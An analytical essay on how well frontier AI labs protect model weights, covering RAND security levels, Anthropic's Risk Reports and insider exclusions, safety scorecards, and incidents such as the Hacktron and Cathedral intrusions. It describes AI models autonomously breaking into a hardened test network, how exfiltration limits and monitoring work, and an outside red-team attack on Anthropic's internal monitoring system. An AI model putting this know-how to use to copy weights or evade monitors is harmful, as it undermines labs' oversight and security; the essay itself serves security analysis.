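A lead that short leaves little room for delay. Suppose a lab is three months ahead and new security measures slow its research by 20%. If its rival continues at full speed, the lead will be gone in 15 months. With a 50% slowdown, which Brundage gives as an example of an unacceptable one, it will be gone in six. If both labs had to adopt the same measures, neither would lose ground to the other, although both could lose ground to a foreign lab that didn't.

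RAND's experts disagreed most about these measures. Some insisted that a lab must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered limits on outgoing data cheap and very effective, while others considered them useless and harmful to research. A good software interface can reduce the conflict between these restrictions and research.

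### Can a lab reach SL5?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that labs would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Money alone can't buy some of what SL5 requires, such as counterintelligence support for staff or secret knowledge of which suppliers to trust. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its employees well enough to keep out a state's spies.

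Even governments have trouble isolating a network. The security company ESET found 17 families of malware that reached isolated networks through USB devices over 15 years. One expert told RAND that tests of classified American networks detect about 300 unintended communications a year.

Brundage thinks protecting AI from the strongest states is hard but possible, and can be worth the cost. Because weights are large and few people need direct access to them, a data centre could send out answers through low-bandwidth, closely monitored channels while keeping the weights inside. Brundage would reserve this protection for the most important models and expects most research secrets would be too costly to protect.

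Brundage gives two examples of things that are well secured but still usable. Countries guard their nuclear weapons well while keeping them ready to launch. The companies that verify the identity of websites routinely protect secret keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, while billions of people rely on those keys.

The signing keys are the closer comparison to model weights, but they are easier to protect. A key is tiny and is used for a few fixed operations, while a large model runs on many chips and researchers constantly change the code around it. Attackers can also misuse a key without stealing it. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued website certificates, and used its keys to create false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians.

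Brundage and RAND mostly agree on what to do next. Both favour confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area, though Brundage notes that it didn't yet work at the scale of a leading model. RAND also suggests developing sealed devices that can run a model but can't output its weights. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also proposes hardware protection and describes defending weights against top attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

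Brundage wants governments to pay for some of this research because, as with safety research, a company may not capture all of the benefits. No lab can reach SL5 by itself today, so falling short of it isn't evidence of under-investment. But if a lab expects to need SL5, failing to start on the buildings and chips that take years could be. The dispute over whether SL5 is feasible has little bearing on what labs that may not yet fully meet SL3 should do first.

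### Attackers that use AI

RAND defined each security level by the attackers it should stop, but chose the measures for each level based on what those attackers could do in 2024. If attackers improve, a lab that keeps the same measures can fall to a lower level.

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network on their own. Government researchers had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The Institute had earlier concluded only that Anthropic's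 Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

The test was easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The researchers had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop customers from using the model for such attacks. The missing safeguards matter less if the attacker is a state with its own model or a thief with stolen weights.

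*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of the model's ability to hack real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest category.

AI can also make repeated attempts affordable. The quickest successful run in the British test took just over five hours and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9. RAND's scores are for a single operation, and an attacker who tries many times is more likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 40% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Real attackers would do worse, because these figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the defender learns nothing from the failures.

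AI may also make it cheaper to find zero-days, or unknown software flaws. RAND cites market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for one, and notes that an attacker with 50 of them is a very different threat from an attacker with two. This is why the higher levels require more independent layers of defence. If small groups could find flaws as quickly as states once did, the two layers required at SL3 might no longer stop a criminal gang.

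AI helps attackers most with digital attacks, and makes little difference to physical break-ins or to what a well-placed spy can do. Defenders can use AI against digital attacks too. For example, a lab can search its own systems for flaws with its newest model before anyone else has access to that model. Software repairs may take only days, but the buildings and chips in the SL5 draft take years, so a lab has to choose them before it knows how capable its attackers' models will be.

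## What labs disclose and outside reviewers find about their security

To place a lab on RAND's scale, an assessor has to know details such as how many copies of the weights exist and who can read them. The lab's own security team can find this out, and outside experts sometimes see part of it. People who compile public scorecards rely mainly on published documents and company surveys. The assessors who can see the most usually work for the lab, so their assessments tend to be less independent than those of outsiders.

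### What Anthropic says about its defences

Anthropic has published more detail than OpenAI about how it secures its model weights. It keeps a public log of changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and began to publish Risk Reports covering all its deployed models. The second report came out on August 14 and is 186 pages long.

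Both reports describe a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which Anthropic applies to its most capable models. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3. It aims to protect the weights from most attackers, such as criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies. In the February report, Anthropic excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new attacks out of zero-days, and insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights.

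Anthropic wrote in February that stopping these attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept the exclusions for sophisticated insiders and state attackers in August and added that no frontier developer, itself included, met that bar. Faisal reports that Anthropic also said it was investing heavily to meet it.

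Anthropic's admission about its own security is credible, because a company gains little by telling customers and spies what it can't stop. Its statement about other labs is weaker evidence, because it can't inspect their systems and its own gap looks less embarrassing if every lab has one. However, RAND reached much the same conclusion in 2024 about attacks by the most capable states.

Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. Its models run on a growing number of computers from several providers, some with better security than others, and AI is improving faster than the defences against it. Measures such as stricter identity checks and defences against distillation also make stealing the weights more attractive to a determined rival, because they make it more expensive to copy a model's abilities through the lab's own service. A lab that spends money on these measures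 may therefore need to spend more on weight security as well.

Anthropic also recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the theft of weights shouldn't significantly increase the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic's current standard doesn't cover those insiders. We would expect this from a lab that thinks strong security is worth having but doesn't want to pay for it alone, though a lab that didn't yet know how to build such security might recommend the same thing.

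### Ten controls without the numbers

The February report lists ten "notable" security controls.

| Control | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying terabytes of weights quickly |
| Approval by a second employee | Theft by one person, or with one stolen account |
| Only approved software on staff devices | Running malware |
| Physical security keys | Stealing logins with a fake web page |
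| Only approved company devices | Logging in from the attacker's own computer |
| Limits on where staff can store weights | Moving a copy outside the secure area |
| Hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts | Using a stolen session for long |
| Separate networks | Moving from a weak system to a sensitive one |
| Central monitoring with automatic alerts | Staying unnoticed |
| Rejection of commands from unapproved networks | Using stolen credentials from elsewhere |

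The measures on the list come from different RAND security levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap* classifies the restriction to approved software as an SL4 measure. The limits on outgoing data fall short of SL4 because Anthropic enforces them in the network, while RAND asks for hardware enforcement. Physical keys are part of SL2.

The strength of some controls depends on numbers that Anthropic doesn't publish. A thief copying a four-terabyte model would need less than four days if outgoing data were limited to 100 megabits per second. At one megabit per second, the thief would need about a year, which would give the security team far more time to notice. A lab could truthfully say that it limits outgoing data in either case.

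In the August report, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't say which six. Readers can't tell whether a caveat covers a rare emergency procedure or exempts half the research staff. The company has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the exceptions would show attackers how to get in. But this means that even an honest lab can't prove much about its security simply by publishing more.

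Anthropic's plans from October 2024 included measures that are missing from the February list, such as planting fake weights as bait for intruders and searching its offices for listening devices. The company may have dropped these measures, or it may use them but prefer not to disclose them. It presented the 2024 plans as non-binding.

### The change of May 2025

Until May 2025, the only insiders explicitly outside the scope of Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning well-placed employees working for a foreign government. On May 14, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders compromised by a state, which it described as a minor revision. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

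Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Skill at espionage doesn't matter, so an engineer with none counts as sophisticated if the job comes with the right permissions. After the change, the standard therefore no longer covered the employees who could most easily steal the weights.

Anthropic makes theft by insiders harder by requiring a second employee's approval and limiting outgoing data, but it doesn't promise that these measures are enough.

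The timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the standard to fit the security it had. A more charitable explanation is that the company had promised too much and corrected the mistake before the promise took effect. The externality explains this exclusion less well than it explains the exclusion of states, because an employee who sold the weights to a competitor would hurt Anthropic badly. Strict access limits slow researchers down, which seems a more likely reason for the change.

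### The dispute over cloud data centres

Anthropic doesn't keep its models only in buildings it controls. Oliver Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this put the company in breach of its own policy. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, published the argument on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, the creator of a scorecard called AI Lab Watch, had raised the issue publicly more than two months before. The argument goes as follows:

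1. ASL-3 promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and the policy makes no exception for teams at the companies that host Anthropic's models.
2. Anthropic sends its weights to many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could arrange physical access for an espionage team, for example by having someone alter the access logs.
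4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could read the weights from a running machine. Anthropic has itself published recommendations for preventing this, most of which were not yet standard practice in data centres.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all of its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. Clinton later wrote that the May 2025 change dealt with Habryka's concern. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He also doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability.

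The argument then moved to who counts as an insider. Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors. Anthropic's reading could also include people at a cloud provider. Habryka estimated that this would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, when most readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy's definition depends on access to the systems that process weights, a much looser condition than permission to handle the weights themselves.

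Habryka's reading of the text seems more natural, since few people would call an executive at a rival company an insider, and Google trains models that compete with Anthropic's. But the practical risk from this route looks small even by Habryka's estimates, which were about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team and about a 6% chance that any of them would think a theft worth attempting within a year.

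The replies didn't settle whether physical access would be enough to get the weights. Clinton understandably declined to discuss specific partnerships, and both replies relied on the scope of the policy. Readers learned that Anthropic considered itself compliant, but not how well a cloud provider's staff could be kept out. An outsider can rarely prove a breach when the company both writes the standard and interprets it.

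Karnofsky argued that an outside standard adds little protection against people with authorised access, because the company already wants to keep that group small and well vetted. This is reasonable for Anthropic's own staff, but the argument is weaker for a cloud provider's staff, because the provider chooses and supervises them but would bear only part of Anthropic's loss. The provider would still have a lot to lose if customers found out. Habryka compares the likely scandal to the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

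Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording. The February 2026 report repeats the definition of a sophisticated insider, so it is still unclear whether a cloud provider's employees count.

### Mistakes in self-assessment

A lab's report can also be wrong because the lab has overlooked a risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It did so after discovering that certain safeguards were missing on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. It had not considered those platforms a source of risk when it wrote the February report. This lapse did not involve stolen weights, but a lab can overlook risks to its weights in the same way, as the invented lab did when it forgot a copy of its weights,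 and would then leave them out of its report.

Other errors are small and hard for a reader to catch. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, appeared on April 7. Three days later, the company clarified that only one key component of its monitoring system had been tested against attack, which nobody outside could have spotted from the text.

Corrections like these make Anthropic's reports more believable, since a company that only wanted to look good would not have published them. Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring for this reason, assuming Anthropic hadn't silently left out the worst problems.

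The weights most worth stealing may belong to models that outsiders know little about. The August report mentions a model that Anthropic intended to use only internally and that was somewhat more capable than any it had released. Readers can't tell from a public list of controls whether such a model is better protected than the ones customers can use.

### What other labs disclose

OpenAI's safety framework requires extra safety and security controls for a model that has reached, or will probably reach, its "Critical" capability level, even if OpenAI never releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this requirement as unusual among the labs' frameworks but finds the details of the extra controls vague or missing. It also notes that a model built only for internal use might never undergo the tests that would show it to be Critical. Anthropic has adopted some SL4-style measures,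 and OpenAI may be doing the same but has published less about them.

Much of the comparable information on other companies comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

| Company | Published safety framework? | Related finding |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes, and an update covers internal use | It is unclear who could halt a release without executives' agreement |
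| Meta | Yes, with more detail on threats than before | Pays outsiders for finding flaws, including some linked to catastrophic risks |
| xAI | Yes | No procedure connects a crossed danger threshold to a decision about release |
| Z.ai | No | Some capacity to respond to incidents and to threats from internal use |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Its model team and its corporate security team both work on safety |
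| DeepSeek | No | Nothing that the index lists as progress |

These findings concern safety frameworks and general management, and none describes how a company protects its weights. Frameworks and management can affect security, but they can't replace guarded servers.

A company's silence about its security is also more worrying if it sells access to secret weights than if it publishes them. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so they don't need to protect those weights from theft, though they still have unreleased models and research secrets to guard. Silence is not proof of weak security, because a lab with excellent defences has a good reason not to describe them, even though buyers often assume the worst when a seller withholds information.

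### The Financial Times report of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal attributes the grade to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Later accounts are less clear about who carried out the reviews. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) attributes only the standards behind the assessment to RAND, but Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessment without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Neither account explains which SL3 measures the labs lacked.

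Brianna Rosen's statement that neither lab fully reaches SL3 is better evidence in one respect, because Rosen spoke on the record and has studied both companies' security practices. Mehta adds that Rosen wants the US government to give labs classified information about threats and specialist help. If labs underestimate foreign spies because they can't see the classified evidence, sharing it could improve their security without changing who bears the losses.

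Anne Neuberger came closest to claiming that the labs under-invest in security. She saw a mismatch between what they say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity, and thought they should "frankly be required to do a lot more". If a company believes its models could help cause a catastrophe in the wrong hands, a security budget that would suit an ordinary software firm is hard to defend. But the published accounts give no spending figures, and a company might exaggerate the power of its products.

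The story came just after US officials revealed that both labs had developed software that could break some of the encryption protecting banks, communications and national security secrets. If a thief obtained this ability, most of the additional harm would fall on people and organisations outside the lab. New capabilities like this can therefore widen the gap between the private and social value of security, even if a lab's defences don't change.

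### How much Anthropic's objection matters

An assessor without internal access can miss defences and grade a lab too low, which is presumably what Anthropic had in mind. But the assessor can also miss weaknesses and grade it too high. On RAND's scale, one hidden weakness can lower the correct grade, while one hidden strength may not raise it. An outsider who toured the invented lab's data centre and read its staff rules might have guessed SL3, two levels too high.

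Anthropic's own documents also support part of the grade. RAND calls reducing insider threats one of the main goals of SL3, but Anthropic's standard doesn't cover threats from the insiders with the most access. Unless its actual defences go well beyond what it promises, Anthropic probably doesn't fully meet SL3. The reviewers needed no secret information to reach that view.

For OpenAI there is less to check the grade against. Its placing depends more heavily on Rosen and the two unnamed people.

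*Closing the AI Security Gap*, written earlier in 2026, gave a similar assessment, describing the security of frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the essay draws on public documents that the later reviewers could also read. Those documents are incomplete, which could have led both to the same mistake.

The grade also roughly matches what a former member of Anthropic's security team expected in 2024, that self-interest might take labs to SL3 and some of them to SL4. If the December report is right, both labs are about as secure as the theory of private incentives predicts. But technical difficulty could also explain the result, because measures above SL3 are much harder to build. SL3 measures that a lab could already put in place but hasn't would better distinguish the two explanations, but the public accounts of the December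 reviews don't identify them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than security. Its summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to June 3, such as research papers and test results, and sent the companies a survey to fill some of the gaps. Seven experts in AI and its governance then gave each company a grade from A to F in each area and justified it in writing. The final scores are averages of the experts' grades, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

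Anthropic got the best overall grade and led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in risk assessment. Google DeepMind also stayed in the top group, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. The industry was weakest in existential safety, which concerns plans for preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar disaster. No company scored above a C-minus in that area.

We can learn little from a company's good overall grade about how well it protects its weights. Anthropic ranks first in the index, but its rank doesn't show whether a spy could copy its weights. The index's summary lists several recommendations for each company, and none is about preventing theft. For example, it recommends that Anthropic restore its commitments to pause development and that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding its safety advisers. These problems may be more important than theft.

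Averages can hide a serious weakness. If all 37 indicators counted equally, improving one of them from an F to an A would raise a company's average by only 0.11 points on the index's four-point scale, about a third of the difference between a B and a B-plus. In practice, the reviewers choose their own weights, so an expert who cares about security could weight it more heavily. RAND's scale doesn't average scores this way.

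The reviewers' freedom also makes small differences between companies hard to interpret. If one of the seven reviewers raised a company's grade in one area from a C to an A, its average in that area would rise by almost 0.3 points. Another panel might rank two companies with similar scores in the opposite order. A wide gap, such as the one between Anthropic and DeepSeek, is more likely to remain if the reviewers change.

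However, experts can spot problems that a checklist might not capture, such as a safety framework that sounds strict but leaves the final decision to the chief executive. The panel found problems of this sort across the industry, where frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker. It also thought that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an unreliable guide to what their companies did.

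### When candour raises or lowers a grade

Scorecards that use public evidence partly measure how much a company publishes. According to the index, Anthropic earned its lead through "relatively strong transparency" along with its safety framework, research and governance. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and its listed improvements include a more detailed published framework. A company can raise its score within weeks by publishing a new document, but moving model weights to a safer building could take years and might not change the score if nobody announced it.

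Giving labs credit for disclosure can be reasonable, because the index is meant to encourage disclosure, which helps outsiders find mistakes, as Habryka's reading of the Anthropic policy shows. But the grade is misleading as a measure of protection, because a lab can get credit for describing ten controls whether or not they would stop anyone.

Candour can also hurt a lab. Suppose two labs have identical security, and one admits that it can't stop a hostile state while the other publishes nothing on the subject. The first may get a better grade on a scorecard, but newspapers may then quote its admission. Something like this happened to Anthropic in December, when reporters cited its August report alongside the leaked grade. OpenAI had published less that critics could quote.

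This also affects the incentive to invest in security, because customers have to rely on others to assess a lab's security. A scorecard that can't distinguish a lab with good security from one that only describes its security well gives companies a stronger reason to work on their descriptions. In the model by Ahnert and colleagues, paid ratings helped only partly, even though they were accurate.

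### Reviews with inside access and published results

None of the assessments above combines full access to a lab with a detailed public result. Anthropic has allowed reviews that come closer to this for other risks. METR used non-public material from Anthropic to review the section of the company's February Risk Report on automated research, which the company argued posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion and raised significant issues with its analytical rigour. A separate METR review (2026) of the risk of sabotage by the Opus 4.6 model also used evidence that Anthropic had not published.

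Someone from METR also spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring system. According to ai.rud.is, they found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. So a lab can give an outsider sensitive access, and the outsider can still publish an unwelcome opinion. None of this work was an audit of the security of model weights, which needs different experts because a person who is good at testing models may know little about locks, staff vetting or cloud accounts.

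Ordinary security audits do give outsiders access. Anthropic wrote in February that it had tried to align its security broadly with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two common business standards, and its earlier report on introducing ASL-3 discusses audits among its security measures. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an accounting firm checks over a period of months whether a company's controls work as the company describes them. ISO 27001 mainly covers how an organisation manages its security risks. Companies normally share the full results with customers only in confidence. Neither audit tests whether the controls would stop a state from stealing several terabytes of weights, so a lab could pass both and still be far from SL4.

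Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now sets out how to select outside reviewers for the company's Risk Reports and when to give them access. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's board, has had the power to request such a review and to approve the reviewers. When the August report came out, the trust had not requested a review of it. Mowshowitz thought the trust should at least request one for the next report.

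Approval by the trust could reduce a conflict of interest, since an auditor who depends on a lab for future work has a reason to be lenient. A review is also more useful if the lab can't decide after reading it whether to publish it.

An auditor could publish its results without helping thieves much by giving the lab's level in each area of security and withholding the details until the lab had repaired the worst problems. For the invented lab, the summary might be that it reached SL3 for its buildings and staff access but SL1 overall because of a forgotten copy of its weights, which it has since deleted. Customers and governments would learn from this that the lab had lost track of a copy, and the summary would be of little use to a spy.

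Even a perfect audit of this kind would only show how good the lab's defences are. To find out whether the lab under-invests in security, the auditor would also have to ask which measures the security team had proposed, what each would have cost, and why managers rejected some of them.

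## Break-ins, leaks and insider cases at AI labs

A break-in tests a lab's defences in practice, which a published list of controls can't do. The public cases include a theft by an employee, a hacker's breach of an internal forum, and two break-ins by security startups seeking publicity. There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of the weights of a leading closed model (one whose maker keeps the weights secret).

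### Cases before 2026

In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with four counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Ding took secrets about Google's AI technology while secretly working for two technology companies based in China. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights. Although the files were valuable to Google, Ding was able to copy them for about a year. Prosecutors later added charges, and in January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

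In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's AI. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board that April. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer data, and they didn't inform the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual without links to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, so for more than a year anyone counting incidents at AI labs from public reports would have missed it.

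The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted didn't require a break-in. Meta was giving its model to approved researchers when somebody posted a copy online. Mistral's chief executive blamed the other leak on an employee of an early customer. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so these leaks are a poor guide to the security of a lab that never does.

### Hacktron's entry into OpenAI

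On July 25, 2026, researchers at the security startup Hacktron got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They combined a flaw in image-processing software on OpenAI's public help forum with a mistake in the company's login system (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026, *Hacking OpenAI*). Through the employees' accounts, they could reach OpenAI's internal code. They proved this by submitting a harmless proposed change, then stopped to avoid learning anything sensitive. They went from the first discovery to the code in less than 72 hours, with help from Anthropic's Claude models.

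OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report. On September 1 it paid the researchers $6,500 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The reward was only for the mistake in OpenAI's own system. OpenAI noted that the programme explicitly excluded the forum, which is hosted by another company, Discourse.

The researchers had access for less than a day, but the flaw existed before they found it. Until OpenAI fixed it, anyone who logged into the forum could have lost control of their account. Hacktron describes reaching accounts and code, but not model weights, though the code may well contain algorithmic secrets. The demonstration doesn't prove that an intruder could have altered OpenAI's software, because anyone with access can propose a change, but other people normally review it before it takes effect.

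Part of the problem lay outside OpenAI. The image software's maintainers had changed the faulty code a year earlier but hadn't documented the change as a security fix, and the forum's version never received it. Hacktron has since found the same software in products from Slack, Meta and GitHub. Examining the shared code has a small externality, because all of these companies would benefit but none has much reason to pay for the whole job.

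Hacktron's reward was modest for access to a leading lab's code. It was 6.5% of OpenAI's maximum, which the company had raised from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). It was also below the lowest market price that RAND cites for a zero-day, though it was 11 times the programme's average payout over three months, which Quinn, a writer for the news site DIGIT, put at $591. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since increased its top reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws.

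### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's defunct cost-cutting office, carried out the October 2026 intrusion that exposed Anthropic's Slack messages. Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), a Peruvian article based on the Washington Post's reporting, says that Cathedral's AI agents got in less than 12 hours after starting. They exploited flaws in other companies' sales and administrative software, and reached meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers as well as the Slack messages.

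Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it affected only limited information in its IT, sales and human resources systems. According to the company, model weights, source code and users' conversations with Claude were safe, and it had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws. It also said that its monitoring had caught some of Cathedral's activity before the startup reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. The word "some" implies that the monitoring missed the rest.

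Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the intrusion's implications for national security. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, while Cathedral said it had followed the standards for security research. The exposed data included some customers' contact and account details, according to the same article.

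Anthropic is right that access to its sales software is far from access to its model weights. A lab that follows RAND's advice keeps the two on separate networks, and nothing Cathedral reached shows that Anthropic hadn't done this. But the information could help a foreign intelligence service get to the weights by recruiting or impersonating an employee, since it would know who was underpaid, who had just received a job offer and how colleagues wrote to each other.

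The weakness is also common outside AI. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, told the Washington Post that connecting outside applications to corporate systems was already a huge problem for everyone. If most companies have this problem, incentives that only AI labs face can't easily explain it.

### Contractors who used Mythos Preview

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic warned the company that a few contractors were using its models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web, the contractors worked for data-labelling vendors, which supply people to rate a model's answers. They had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model.

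The key gave the contractors access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests about biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the access route the same day. The contractors didn't take any model weights, or reach customer data or the company's core networks.

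Anthropic could at least cancel the key, which it couldn't have done with a stolen copy of the model. But two weeks of unfiltered answers might be enough for someone who wanted help with one dangerous project.

Anthropic revised its February risk estimate because biological filters on the same platforms had blocked nothing from May 2025 to April 2026. Somebody had applied a setting intended only for internal use, which also turned off the records that would have revealed the gap. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged around 133 million messages and answers with the models. Many of the vendors couldn't screen out people who might want to build a biological weapon, and Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job testing its models for dangerous behaviour.

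Anthropic then had one of its models search the transcripts for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk, but nearly all came from the company's own teams or from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other problems of this kind that it didn't know about.

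### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that somebody had put it there about two days earlier. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), people in the room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. OpenAI found that the device's contents were encrypted.

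The room had no camera at the time, so OpenAI installed one. The FBI says the new camera later recorded an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, entering the room and checking behind the television. Other cameras had shown him near the room about half a dozen times in September, though he wasn't authorized to use it. He was arrested on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

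Alfozan is charged with one count of intercepting or trying to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese article based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

Prosecutors have not charged the former OpenAI engineer with stealing trade secrets or spying for a foreign government, but they cited his links to Saudi Arabia when they argued that he might flee. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays a WIRED story, reports that they alleged a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project there. A judge kept him in custody in October but allowed his release on a $1 million bond on November 24, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi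 ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

The defence said that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for either theory. Prosecutors replied that this wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, according to CNBC reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). So far, the case is good evidence that somebody hid a recorder in a sensitive room at a leading lab, but it does little to show who wanted the recordings.

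Labs spend money to guard against threats from their own staff. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve watching employees. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter. Before selling shares to the public in November, Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. This spending fits the expectation that labs guard against losses they would bear themselves.

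### Why the public cases are a skewed sample

Security startups publish their successful break-ins. Hacktron had spent months looking for flaws at leading AI companies, and an article about a lab that kept its researchers out would have attracted fewer customers. The publicity can be worth much more than the reward. On November 2, a week after the story about Anthropic, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defences. It announced similar work with Hacktron on November 6, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Startups that want such contracts have a reason to make their findings sound alarming, but OpenAI is unlikely to have hired either company if it thought their skills were ordinary.

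Officials have their own reasons to publicise a case. In the Justice Department's announcement of the OpenAI arrest, the director of national intelligence said the arrest showed the importance of winning the "global super intelligence race" and praised President Trump's new AI task force.

Bug bounties also distort the count. A lab that invites researchers to attack it will probably have more public break-ins than one that threatens to sue them, and the invitation may make it safer. So we can't rank labs' security by counting their public incidents.

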